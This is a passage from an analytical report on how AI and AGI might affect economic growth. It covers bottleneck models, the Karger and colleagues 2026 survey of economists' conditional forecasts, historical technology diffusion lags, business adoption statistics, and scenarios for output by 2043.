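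Small changes to the factors also compound. Jones and Tonetti note that, in the same year as Acemoglu's estimate, Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his choices and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times as much. That doesn't require any single dramatic assumption. If 60% of work is exposed, half of it is worth automating and the labour saving is 40%, the factors multiply to 6.4% over ten years, or about 0.6 points a year. *AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's estimate with one by Anthropic and traces the whole difference to the time saved per task, since both use nearly the same values for the share of work affected and for labour's share.

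Two estimates fall in between. In 2024, the OECD estimated that AI would add 0.25–0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth over a decade. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses Acemoglu's framework and counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. It projects a boost that peaks at about 0.2 points a year in the early 2030s and leaves output 1.5% higher by 2035. Like Acemoglu's, both estimates assume generative AI that helps with or takes over part of today's office work, not robots that can do most physical jobs or AI that runs its own research.

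Acemoglu's method could not produce explosive growth even with the most generous inputs. If all work were exposed to AI and worth automating, and labour costs fell to zero, the estimated productivity gain would equal labour's share of costs. That share is 53%, which gives growth of about 4.3% a year for ten years. The method relies on Hulten's theorem, an approximation for small changes, whereas the bottleneck formula gives unlimited output under full automation. Acemoglu's low estimate is therefore no evidence against explosive growth after AGI, because his method assumes that AI only modestly improves an otherwise unchanged economy.

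### Whether automation can outrun the bottlenecks

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made the most systematic case for explosive growth in their 2023 review. They based it on a loop in which output pays for more AI workers, which raise output further. They added that a burst of automation within a few years would raise output very quickly even if growth later ran into limits. They assessed nine objections, including bottlenecks, regulation and the difficulty of controlling AI, and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. But they stopped short of high confidence, leaving open how strongly governments would regulate, how far physical bottlenecks would slow production, and how fast automation could happen.

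Their point about a burst changes how to read the 19% for cognitive work. If AI took over all of that work in three years, 19% would mean growth of about 6% a year. Growth would be 14% a year if the displaced workers moved into physical jobs in time, and about 34% if the stock of capital also doubled. The last case counts as explosive growth by most definitions, even though a third of the economy would still depend on human physical labor. But it would end after three years, and it would require retraining tens of millions of people and an unprecedented construction boom, so even 14% seems optimistic.

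Silicon Continent's *Can AI solve Europe's problems?* reports a similar claim from Epoch AI. In Epoch's models, GDP grows by more than 20% a year once AI automates about 30% of tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, making 30% of them free raises output by 43%, which is about two years of growth at that rate. The claim can hold only if AI automates the 30% quickly and then continues to automate more tasks.

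Sustained explosive growth needs rapid automation for much longer. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if capital's share of income stays constant, automation adds x / (1 − σ) to the growth of output per worker, where x is the share of remaining human tasks that firms automate each year. With σ at 0.3, the historical rate of 1.7% adds about 2.4 percentage points. Adding 30 points would require x to be 21%, about twelve times the historical rate. After ten years at that pace, people would be doing only about a tenth of the tasks they do now. Explosive growth is therefore possible before all bottlenecks disappear, but firms would have to keep clearing them at a rate no economy has come near.

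Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that this will happen. It expects that once robots with general abilities exist, human labour will no longer be a bottleneck, and an elasticity estimated from an economy of human workers will stop mattering. The post predicts such robots by around 2030 and growth of at least 30% by 2040. It attributes nearly all of its disagreement with Jones to when the robots arrive, since his slow simulation implies that machines won't match people at general labour until the 2040s or later.

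The argument is a sound reading of the model, because growth in the simulations does explode once machines can do everything, but the date is much harder to defend. The post extends METR's time horizons from software to physical work and describes the remaining problems in robotics as ordinary hardware engineering. Even if that is right and a robot works in 2030, production would still have to grow to the tens of millions a year that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought a large AI workforce would need. Mines, power stations and land would then be among the bottlenecks. Conversable Economist adds political and organisational change, which more intelligence may do little to speed up.

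Research also has bottlenecks, which could slow the inventions that would clear bottlenecks elsewhere in the economy. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines. Making the machines 1% better speeds up research by 1% times their share of the budget. That share falls as the machines improve, because more money goes to the tasks that still need people. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, infinitely capable AI that does half of the research tasks makes progress at most four times as fast as when people and machines cost the same. If AI does 90% of the tasks, the limit is 100 times.

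These limits differ between fields. Designing a cancer drug involves tests on cells, animals and finally people, whereas a program can check much of software work within minutes. AI could therefore reach the 90% case in software long before it does in medicine or materials. Robots depend on materials, motors and batteries as well as software. A forecast of explosive growth before 2043 has to assume that AI also speeds up those slower fields, early enough to leave time to build the factories.

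## What economists expect AI to do to growth

Growth models allow anything from a barely visible gain to runaway growth, so economists still have to judge which outcomes are likely. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists to forecast US growth, first overall and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress. The conditional forecasts show how much growth these economists expect if advanced AI does arrive.

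### The people and the scenarios

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Besides the economists, it included 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy institutes), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Answering took about eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour for up to ten hours. Of the economists, 43 work on growth and technology and 24 on the economics of AI. Only two came from a list of well-known economists that included Nobel laureates.

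The economists who answered were less experienced and more European than those on the invitation list. About 35% worked in North America and 60% in Europe, compared with 55% and 41% of the list. Karger and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to under-represented kinds of economist, which lowered the growth forecasts slightly. The other groups' forecasts have no such correction.

Each scenario describes what AI can do by the end of 2030.

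| Scenario | Office work and research | Physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI does half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day | Robots can unload dishwashers in some homes |
| Moderate | AI does almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | Robots wash dishes as fast as people, and robotaxis drive anywhere people can |
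| Rapid | AI outperforms all freelance software engineers, paralegals and clerical workers, and manages companies like a highly competent chief executive | Robots do chores in any home faster and more reliably than most people, and the most skilled factory work |

A capability counts only if AI can do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The rapid scenario therefore comes close to meeting the 2023 contest's definition of transformative AGI, twelve years before the contest's deadline. The scenarios don't specify how widely people would use the technology, and according to the instructions, regulation, social norms or practical difficulties could delay its use. Participants gave the probability that a panel of experts would pick each scenario as the best overall match.

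### Growth near its recent rate, even with very capable AI

In the next table, the chance of the rapid scenario is each group's average answer, and the growth rates are medians for yearly US GDP growth.

| Group | Chance of rapid scenario | Growth 2025–29 | 2025–29 if rapid | Growth 2045–49 | 2045–49 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 16% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
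| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 18% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists gave the moderate scenario 47% and the slow one 39%, so they did expect substantial progress in AI. For 2045–49, their median growth forecasts were 2.0% in the slow scenario and 2.8% in the moderate one. Weighting the three scenarios by their chances gives

0.39 × 2.0% + 0.47 × 2.8% + 0.14 × 3.5% = 2.6%

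which is close to their overall forecast of 2.5%. If they had expected 30% growth in the rapid scenario, the same chances would have given 6.3%. Their forecast stays near the recent rate mainly because they expect even the most capable AI to add only about one percentage point to growth. An economist with these conditional forecasts who became certain of the rapid scenario would still predict only 3.5%.

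A steady 2.5% is more optimistic than most other forecasts. Of nine others for 2025–29, mostly by government agencies and private forecasters, eight fall between 1.9% and 2.1%. The exception is the White House budget office's 2.8%. Two official projections for the late 2040s, when the population will be older, give 1.3% and 1.6%. The economists' long-run forecast was therefore about one percentage point above the usual view before anyone asked them to assume rapid progress. The difference is smaller for TFP, which they expected to grow 1.5% a year in the late 2040s, while the Congressional Budget Office expected 1.1%.

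They were also much less certain about a world with rapid progress. Under the rapid scenario, the median economist's 80% range for growth in 2045–49 ran from 1.0% to 7.0%, and the median AI expert's ran from 2.3% to 9.3%. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' individual forecasts, the chance of growth above 10% was about 5% if rapid progress occurred and under 1% overall. For AI experts, the chances were about 10% and 1.4%. As a group, the economists considered a shrinking economy nearly as likely as growth above 10% under the rapid scenario. One economist wrote that people might lose control of AI systems, or that large-scale war or a biological weapon might destroy most of civilisation.

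GDP grows so little in the rapid scenario partly because fewer people work. In January 2025, 62.6% of Americans aged 16 and over had a job or were looking for one. Economists expected this share to fall to 59.2% by 2050 with slow AI progress and 55.0% with rapid progress. In a population of about 270 million, that 4.2-point difference is 11 million workers, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million. Economists also expected output per hour to grow 4.0% a year in the late 2040s under the rapid scenario. With GDP growing only 3.5%, total hours worked would have to fall by roughly 0.5% a year.

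One extra point of growth still makes a large difference over 25 years. The published totals imply a GDP of about $23.6 trillion in 2025, which grows at 2.5% a year in the overall forecast to reach $43.7 trillion in 2050. In the rapid scenario, growth is 3.3% a year for five years, about 3.4% for the next fifteen and 3.5% for the last five, and GDP reaches $54.7 trillion, 25% more than in the overall forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter account of the survey, compares that 25% difference to the growth of the economy since 2016, and notes that the United States last had a decade of growth above 3.5% in 1992–2001.

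A comparison with the slow scenario comes closer to measuring AI's whole effect. With 2.0% growth throughout, the economy reaches about $38.7 trillion, so the economy with rapid progress is about 41% larger. In the bottleneck formula, a gain of that size comes from making 29% of all work free if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, or 55% if it is 0.3. So the median economist's forecast is compatible with a great deal of automation if bottlenecks are as tight as Jones and Tonetti think. If they are looser, the forecast can be right only if firms leave most of AI's abilities unused for two decades.

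In their written explanations, economists most often cited the slow spread of new technologies as a limit on growth. They also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population, falling immigration, and shortages of energy and chips. Several doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has. Respondents with the highest forecasts often argued that AI would produce scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these obstacles.

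### Whether the dispute is about AI or about economics

In a 2025 post on forecasts of AI and growth, the economist Tom Cunningham wrote, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." If he is right, sceptics and enthusiasts would forecast similar growth once they agreed on what AI will be able to do. Karger and colleagues quote this claim and test it with their survey.

They split the variance of the growth forecasts (the average squared distance from the mean) into four parts. The variance describes growth rates drawn at random by picking an economist, then a scenario using that economist's probabilities, then a growth rate from the range the economist gave for that scenario. The results vary both because economists disagree with each other and because each is unsure. The table shows how much each part contributes to the variance for growth in 2025–29.

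| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will occur | 0.3% |

Disagreement about AI's effects therefore contributes about fifty times as much as disagreement about AI progress. The shares for 2045–49 are similar, at 19.4% and 0.3%. These results are easy to misread. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* quotes an announcement that attributes 5.2% of the variance to disagreement about AI capabilities. The paper's figure for all variance between scenarios is 5.1%, and nearly all of that comes from each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen.

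The 0.3% has a simple explanation. For this analysis, Karger and colleagues merged the slow and moderate scenarios. If G is the gap between average growth with and without the rapid scenario, and p is the probability each economist gives to that scenario, their method amounts to

variance from disagreement about the scenario = G² × variance of p

The published results imply that G is about one percentage point and that p has a standard deviation of about eight percentage points. The product is 1² × 0.08², or about 0.006, out of a total variance of 2.2. Even if half the economists had been certain of the rapid scenario and the other half certain that it would not happen, the variance of p and the product would each have been only 0.25. That is still less than the 0.36 contributed by disagreement about effects.

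Disagreement about AI progress can't matter much among people who think rapid progress would change growth by only one point. If these economists had expected a change of ten points, the probabilities they gave would have contributed about 0.64, nearly twice as much as their actual disagreement about effects. Cunningham's claim could therefore hold among people who expect powerful AI to transform the economy, even though it fails for these economists.

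Merging the slow and moderate scenarios also treats an economist who expects slow progress and one who expects moderate progress as agreeing about AI, and counts the difference in their growth forecasts as disagreement about its effects. Economists differed widely on how likely slow progress is, with the middle half of their probabilities ranging from 17% to 60%. But their median growth forecasts for 2025–29 in the two scenarios are only 0.6 percentage points apart. By a rough calculation, correcting for the merger would add one or two percentage points to the 0.3% attributed to disagreement about AI progress, so disagreement about effects would still be much larger.

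Differences in what people imagined when they read the same scenario are harder to correct for. Each scenario combines office work, research and robotics. Karger and colleagues accept that different readings would weaken their case against Cunningham, but they think the effect was small because the written explanations were fairly consistent. Participants who departed from the scenarios mostly assumed faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics. This could matter a lot, because capable robots would remove many of the bottlenecks that hold growth down. Two economists might forecast different growth in the "rapid" scenario because only one of them assumed capable robots.

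The problem is worse for the late 2040s because the scenarios don't cover AI after 2030. One economist might assume that progress then stops, and another that it continues for fifteen years. Their growth forecasts would differ because they disagree about AI, but the difference would appear in the calculation as a disagreement about economics. The result for 2025–29 is therefore better evidence against Cunningham than the result for 2045–49.

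A second test is to compare the forecasts of different groups. Economists and AI experts gave the rapid scenario almost the same chance, 14% and 16%. If they disagreed only about AI, their growth forecasts within that scenario should be similar. For 2025–29 the forecasts are fairly close, at 3.3% and 3.7%, but for 2045–49 they are 3.5% and 5.3%. The scenarios don't specify what AI can do in that later period, so this comparison doesn't rule out Cunningham's view.

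### What the survey could have missed

A superforecaster who took part in the survey criticised its results in Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026). He thinks many of the survey's forecasts will prove too cautious by a factor of around ten. He no longer had his own answers but reported those he gave to similar questions on another of the Institute's surveys. There he gave the rapid scenario a 49% chance and expected growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, which would multiply output by about 260.

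Bayesian Investor doubts that the AI experts were typical of their field. The organisers contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 of them (3%) completed the survey. Their list for AI companies had 2,209 names, including some duplicates, and they got 30 completed surveys from it. He suspects that the employees who expected the least from AI were the most willing to spend hours away from their work. That is plausible but untested, and some people with high forecasts did take part, since a quarter of the AI experts gave a median forecast of at least 10% for growth in 2045–49 under the rapid scenario.

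Participants also saw a chart of past growth beside each question, which Karger and colleagues say may have anchored their answers to the past. The job forecasts are consistent with this. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms every paralegal and clerical worker by the end of 2030, yet economists expected business and analytical work to employ about 20% of the labour force in 2050, as it does now. They may have expected new office jobs to replace the old ones, but some may have just extended the line on the chart. Hiding the chart from a random half of participants would show how much it affects their forecasts.

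The periods covered by the growth questions are a bigger problem for anyone interested in 2043. The first runs from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030, so it ends almost a year before the date of the scenarios, and much of 2025 had passed when the survey opened. Raising average growth over those five years from 2.5% to 3.3% takes a total of four extra percentage points. If AI had no effect before 2028, it would have to add about two points in each of the last two years. The 3.3% forecast therefore implies a stronger effect from AI than the five-year average suggests.

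The second period begins in 2045, after 2043. One economist explained that growth would be fastest while firms were adopting AI and would slow once they had finished, so the forecast for the late 2040s depended on when adoption happened. The economy could grow by 15% a year for seven years in the 2030s, return to 3.5%, and still match the median forecast for both periods. The $54.7 trillion figure would not include such a boom because it is based on a straight line between the two growth rates.

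Bayesian Investor thinks that many participants imagined AI progress halting around 2030, which let them avoid making an unusual forecast. He expects growth to stay high after 2030 in either the moderate or the rapid scenario, though this again depends on capable robots arriving early. He also argues that robot production could grow by more than 20% a year, as manufacturing often can. But a single industry can grow at that rate for years while the rest of the economy barely changes.

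Karger and colleagues also capped growth forecasts at 10% in their pooled analysis, so a forecast of 32% counted as 10%. The cap doesn't affect the medians, but it hides how far the highest forecasts were from the rest. It shrinks both the gap between scenarios and the disagreement within them, so it is unclear which side of the argument with Cunningham it favours.

They also fitted a symmetrical bell curve to each person's growth forecasts. For the median economist's answers of 1.0%, 3.5% and 7.0% in the rapid scenario, the curve has a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. Growth of 30% is more than eleven standard deviations from the centre, so the curve makes it practically impossible, although the economist never said it was. Only a lopsided curve can represent the view that growth will probably be 3% but has a small chance of being 30%, so the pooled chances of very fast growth are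 probably too low.

Finally, the variance analysis leaves out sets of answers that contradicted each other under this method, including 22% of the AI experts' forecasts for 2025–29. Contradictions are more likely when someone assigns a high probability to the rapid scenario but gives a narrow overall range for growth. The exclusions may therefore have removed some of the people whose growth forecasts depended most on AI progress.

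### A newer panel and the Clark Center polls

The Institute gave a shorter version of the survey to its regular panel between February 9 and March 2, 2026. The next table compares the median answers. In the main survey, the median economist gave the rapid scenario a 10% chance. The average was 14% because a minority gave much higher figures.

| Group | Chance of rapid, main survey | Chance of rapid, panel | Long-run growth if rapid, main survey | Long-run growth if rapid, panel |
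|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% | 20% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| AI experts | 15% | 23% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 15% | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| Public | 19% | 20% | 4.5% | 5.0% |

The panel's economists thought rapid progress twice as likely as the main survey's respondents did, but they still forecast 2.5% growth for 2025–29. Adding ten percentage points to the chance of a scenario that raises growth by one point adds only 0.1 of a point to the forecast. The higher chances may reflect AI models released in the four months after the main survey began, but the panel also had different members.

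The panel's forecasts may cover the missing years. According to Bayesian Investor, its long-run question covered the whole period from 2030 to 2050, although Karger and colleagues compare the answers with their own for 2045–49. If he is right, a boom in the 2030s would count toward the average. Seven years of 15% growth followed by thirteen of 3.5% would average about 7.4% a year. The panel's median economist expected 4.0% under the rapid scenario and gave only a 10% chance to growth above 7.1%. On that reading, most of these economists thought a boom before 2050 was unlikely.

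Both sets of answers predate most of the progress of 2026. By September, the newest models could reportedly complete about half of the software tasks that take a person a working week. The moderate scenario requires AI to complete almost all such freelance jobs by the end of 2030, so the 39% probability given to slow progress now looks too high, at least for software. Moving all 39 points to the moderate scenario would raise the economists' weighted growth forecast for 2045–49 from 2.6% to 2.9%. Evidence of faster AI progress would therefore barely change the forecast unless economists also saw AI raising output faster than they expected.

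The Clark Center, which regularly polls prominent American economists, has asked its panel whether AI will substantially raise growth or unemployment over the next decade. In Karger and colleagues' summary, most agreed that AI would raise productivity but were uncertain by how much. The polls include the well-known economists who are nearly absent from the main survey, but the Clark Center doesn't ask them for numbers. Someone who accepts Acemoglu's estimate of less than a tenth of a percentage point a year and someone who expects explosive growth could both agree that AI will raise productivity.

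## How long new capabilities take to reach output and jobs

Many of the economists in the 2026 survey said they forecast modest growth because firms and households are slow to adopt new technologies. Electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity noticeably. If AI takes as long, AGI could arrive well before 2043 and still have little effect on that year's output. Others expect AI to spread much faster, because it is software and can help install itself.

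### From a capable system to GDP

Suppose an insurance company buys an AI system that can settle claims. At first, its staff use it only to draft letters. Each letter takes less time, but every claim still waits for the same approvals, so the company settles about as many claims as before. To gain more from the AI, managers have to reorganise the work so that the AI settles simple claims and people handle disputed ones. The company then has to digitise old records, connect the AI to computer systems from the 1990s and retrain its staff. A regulator may also insist that a person review every refusal.

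Even after all this, GDP might not change. If the company settles the same number of claims with half the staff, its profits rise, but the country produces more only when the other half find work elsewhere. Official statistics also miss some benefits. Someone who gets good tax advice from a free chatbot instead of paying an accountant is better off, but measured GDP falls.

Reorganisation can also make productivity look worse before it looks better, a pattern that the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a company of 100 people makes 100 units a year, then assigns ten people to redesign its work for two years. Output falls to 90 units a year, so measured productivity drops by 10%. The ten are building something valuable, but national accounts mostly don't count it as investment. When they return to their old jobs, the company makes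 120 units a year. Measured productivity rises by a third from its low point, but the lasting gain over the original level is 20%. A useless redesign would produce the same initial dip, which is a problem for the J-curve as an explanation.

### What happened with electricity and computers

Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882. In 1900, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share reached about half only around 1920. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, and many early adopters just replaced that engine with an electric motor. The larger gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines in the order of the work, which often required a new building. Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, about forty years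 after Edison's station opened.

Computers took less time, though how much less depends on the starting point. Intel began selling the first commercial microprocessor in 1971, and IBM launched its personal computer in 1981. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth picked up around 1995, 24 years after the microprocessor and 14 years after the IBM personal computer. Growth slowed again about ten years later.

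Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after invention. The lag varied widely. An earlier version of the paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008), reported a mean of 47 years and a standard deviation of 39, with differences between technologies accounting for just over half of the variance. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the data to 31 technologies and found that the lag had fallen from 50 years for pre-1950 technologies to 15 years for post-2000 technologies.

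These lags are a poor guide to how long AI will take to change a rich economy. They measure the average time a technology takes to arrive in a country, across many poor countries, so they are probably too long for the United States. But they leave out the time between a technology's arrival and its use by most firms, which may be decades. The drop to 15 years may also be partly an artefact, because nobody can yet have observed a 40-year lag for something invented after 2000.

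### Whether AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow diffusion in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. As a review in the online journal Jotwell explains, they separate invention, innovation and diffusion. Training a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool with it is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool widely is diffusion. They think most advances in generative AI so far have been inventions.

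Faster invention doesn't necessarily speed up the other two stages. In a talk with the same title, Narayanan stressed that there is a large gap between models and products, and that evaluating a model doesn't show whether a product is useful. The essay also argues that safety limits the pace wherever mistakes can do serious harm. One example is a sepsis-prediction program that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Doctors can discover such failures only by trying a system on real patients, and better software doesn't shorten the time patients take to fall ill or recover.

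A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies, because a slow transformation could still be different in kind from earlier ones. This is a reasonable objection to the word "normal", but it doesn't resolve the dispute about speed.

AI could spread through the economy faster than electricity did because most firms can already reach an AI model over the internet, whereas factories needed wiring, motors and often new buildings before they could make full use of electricity. When a developer improves its model, customers can switch the same day. AI agents can also help with their own installation, for example by writing the code that connects them to an insurer's old computer systems. Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* (2026) reports some early evidence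 of this from a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with AI coding tools.

AGI might make much of the reorganisation unnecessary. Companies have to rearrange their work around a new tool, but they already know how to hire people. An AI that could join meetings, read shared files, ask colleagues questions and do an entire job could take over an existing role. Leopold Aschenbrenner calls such a system a "drop-in remote worker". It would still face rules about liability and professional licences, and it could do only remote jobs. Current AI can't replace most workers in this way, so data on its adoption are only a weak test of this argument. AGI could spread faster than a normal technology even if today's AI does not.

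### How many firms use AI, and how much

The longest official series on business use of AI comes from the US Census Bureau, which surveys businesses every two weeks. It first asked whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services". The share that said yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). In November 2025, the bureau changed the question to ask about "any business function" (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). The share immediately rose to about 17%, mostly because of the new wording. It reached 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the bureau's data by the consultancy Kent Applied.

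The bureau then changed the question again, because an executive order had told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reproduces all three versions of the question. In the first results after the change, the share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Later figures are therefore hard to compare with earlier ones.

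Other surveys find much higher AI use. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) counts businesses that paid for an AI product. Goldman Sachs surveyed former participants in its small-business programme, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, shows how much the method matters, finding that 18% of firms used AI but those firms employed 32% of workers.

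| Measure | Date | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Census, producing goods or services | September 2023 | 3.7% |
| Census, producing goods or services | Late 2025 | About 10% |
| Census, any business function | November 2025 | 17.3% |
| Census, any business function | Early October 2026 | 24.6% |
| Census, firms with at least 250 employees | Early October 2026 | 41% |
| Businesses paying for AI | September 2026 | More than 50% |
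| Executives in four countries | Early 2026 | 69% |
| Goldman Sachs programme | August 2026 | 86% |

The share of firms using a new technology often roughly follows a logistic curve, on which the ratio of firms using it to firms not using it grows at a constant rate. In the Census data on the second question, this ratio rose from 0.21 to 0.33 in less than eleven months, or by about 66% a year. If that rate continues and every firm eventually adopts AI, half of American firms will use it by the end of 2028 and 90% by 2033. The time firms take to start using AI is therefore unlikely to delay its effects beyond 2043.

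*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions. Tabarrok reports that in the same survey, 64% of adopters had changed nothing about the business to use AI, and only 15% had built new workflows. The J-curve is therefore a weak explanation for the small gains so far. If most adopters have not reorganised anything, they can't have made much unmeasured investment in reorganisation, though the largest firms may be exceptions.

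AI may so far have been used in only a small share of working time. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) reports that 41% of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, up from 33% in August 2024. Executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If the workers who used it did so for as long, in a 40-hour week, a rough estimate of the share of working time involving AI is 0.41 × 1.5/40, or about 1.5%. Doubling the output of those hours would raise total output by about 1.5%, spread over the three years since ChatGPT appeared. But hours of human use will become a less informative measure of AI's contribution as more firms let AI agents work unattended.

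### Revenue, earnings and software

Revenue is growing much faster. Todd put the combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion in July 2026. Such figures are unaudited, come from the companies or press reports, and are usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. The total is only about 0.1% of world output. If it kept tripling each year, as it has recently, it would reach about $8 trillion in four years, close to Davidson's figure of $10 trillion a year for AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks. If it only doubled each year, it would reach $1.6 trillion in that time.

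Revenue measures what customers pay, which may be much more or less than the value they get. In McKinsey's survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function, but only 37% reported a positive effect on earnings before interest and taxes. Among organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, the share expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, but it stayed at 22% among smaller ones. This is some evidence against very fast diffusion, since small firms can buy the same software and have fewer old systems to connect it to.

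Programming is where AI should raise output soonest, because AI is very good at it and programmers adopted it early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, test it and find users, so much of the gain in coding did not reach customers. Some of the extra code could still lead to releases later.

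### Jobs and productivity

Few firms report that AI has changed how many people they employ. In the latest Census supplement, 95.7% reported no effect over the previous six months, 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease. But among firms where AI had taken over some employee tasks, the share describing the number of tasks as large rose from 2.4% to 7.1% in two years. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also found that firms using AI in more functions were more likely to report job cuts.

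Research at Stanford gives more reason for concern about young workers. Although the title of their August 2026 update begins "No Widespread Displacement", Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Critics point out that technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, which would also have hurt beginners in those jobs. The Census answers don't settle the matter, because a firm that hires two graduates instead of three may not attribute the difference to AI, or even see it as a change in total employment.

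The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports preliminary official data showing that output per hour in American business grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter. Output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, but AI can't explain all of this increase because the faster period began three years before ChatGPT. Growth over the latest four quarters was 2.1%, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, so productivity did not accelerate in a year when AI use was rising quickly.

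Productivity figures also could not reliably show a gain of a few tenths of a percentage point. In March 2026, the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%, mainly because it had revised down the number of hours people worked. Labour's share of output, at 53.0%, was the lowest since the series began in 1947. Nordhaus's tests for a singularity would require that share to fall, but it can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

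Executives expect larger effects soon. Nine in ten of those surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect from AI on employment or productivity over the past three years, but on average they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three. That would add nearly half a percentage point a year to productivity growth. Firms have recently predicted their own use of AI well. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using it within six months, and just over 21% did, according to TechInformed's account of research by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. But firms have much less experience predicting what they will gain from it.

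### If AGI arrived in 2035

Suppose AGI arrives at the start of 2035 and would eventually double output compared with its previous trend. Let the lag be the time until half of that gain has appeared, and suppose 1% of it appears immediately. If the gain follows a logistic curve, the share that has appeared after t years with a lag of L years is

share = 1 / (1 + 99^(1 − t/L))

Eight years later, at the start of 2043, the three lags give very different economies.

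| Lag | Half of the gain by | Share of the gain by 2043 | Average extra growth, 2035–43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2040 | 94% | 8.5 points a year |
| 15 years | 2050 | 10% | 1.1 points a year |
| 30 years | 2065 | 3% | 0.3 points a year |

With a five-year lag, the effects would be obvious. If the economy would otherwise have grown by 2.5% a year, growth would peak at about 20%, still below the 30% usually used as the threshold for explosive growth. With the same lag, AGI would eventually have to triple output for growth to reach 30% in the fastest year.

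If the lag were 15 years, similar to the time between the IBM personal computer and the productivity boom of the 1990s, AGI would add about one percentage point to annual growth. That is roughly what the median economist in the 2026 survey expected from rapid AI progress. An economist who forecasts one extra point may therefore still think AI will eventually double output, but slowly. If the lag were 30 years, which is still shorter than electricity's, economists in 2043 might disagree about whether AGI had affected productivity at all.

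Evidence from current AI favours the longer lags. Firms are trying AI quickly, but few have reorganised around it, and its effect on productivity is hard to detect. A five-year lag would have no precedent across a whole economy, and the main reason to take it seriously is that AGI might replace remote workers without much reorganisation. Even a modest chance of a five-year lag can account for most of the gain expected by 2043. A forecaster who gives it a 20% chance, and the two longer lags 50% and 30%, should expect about a quarter of the gain by then, with three-quarters of that expected gain coming from the five-year case.

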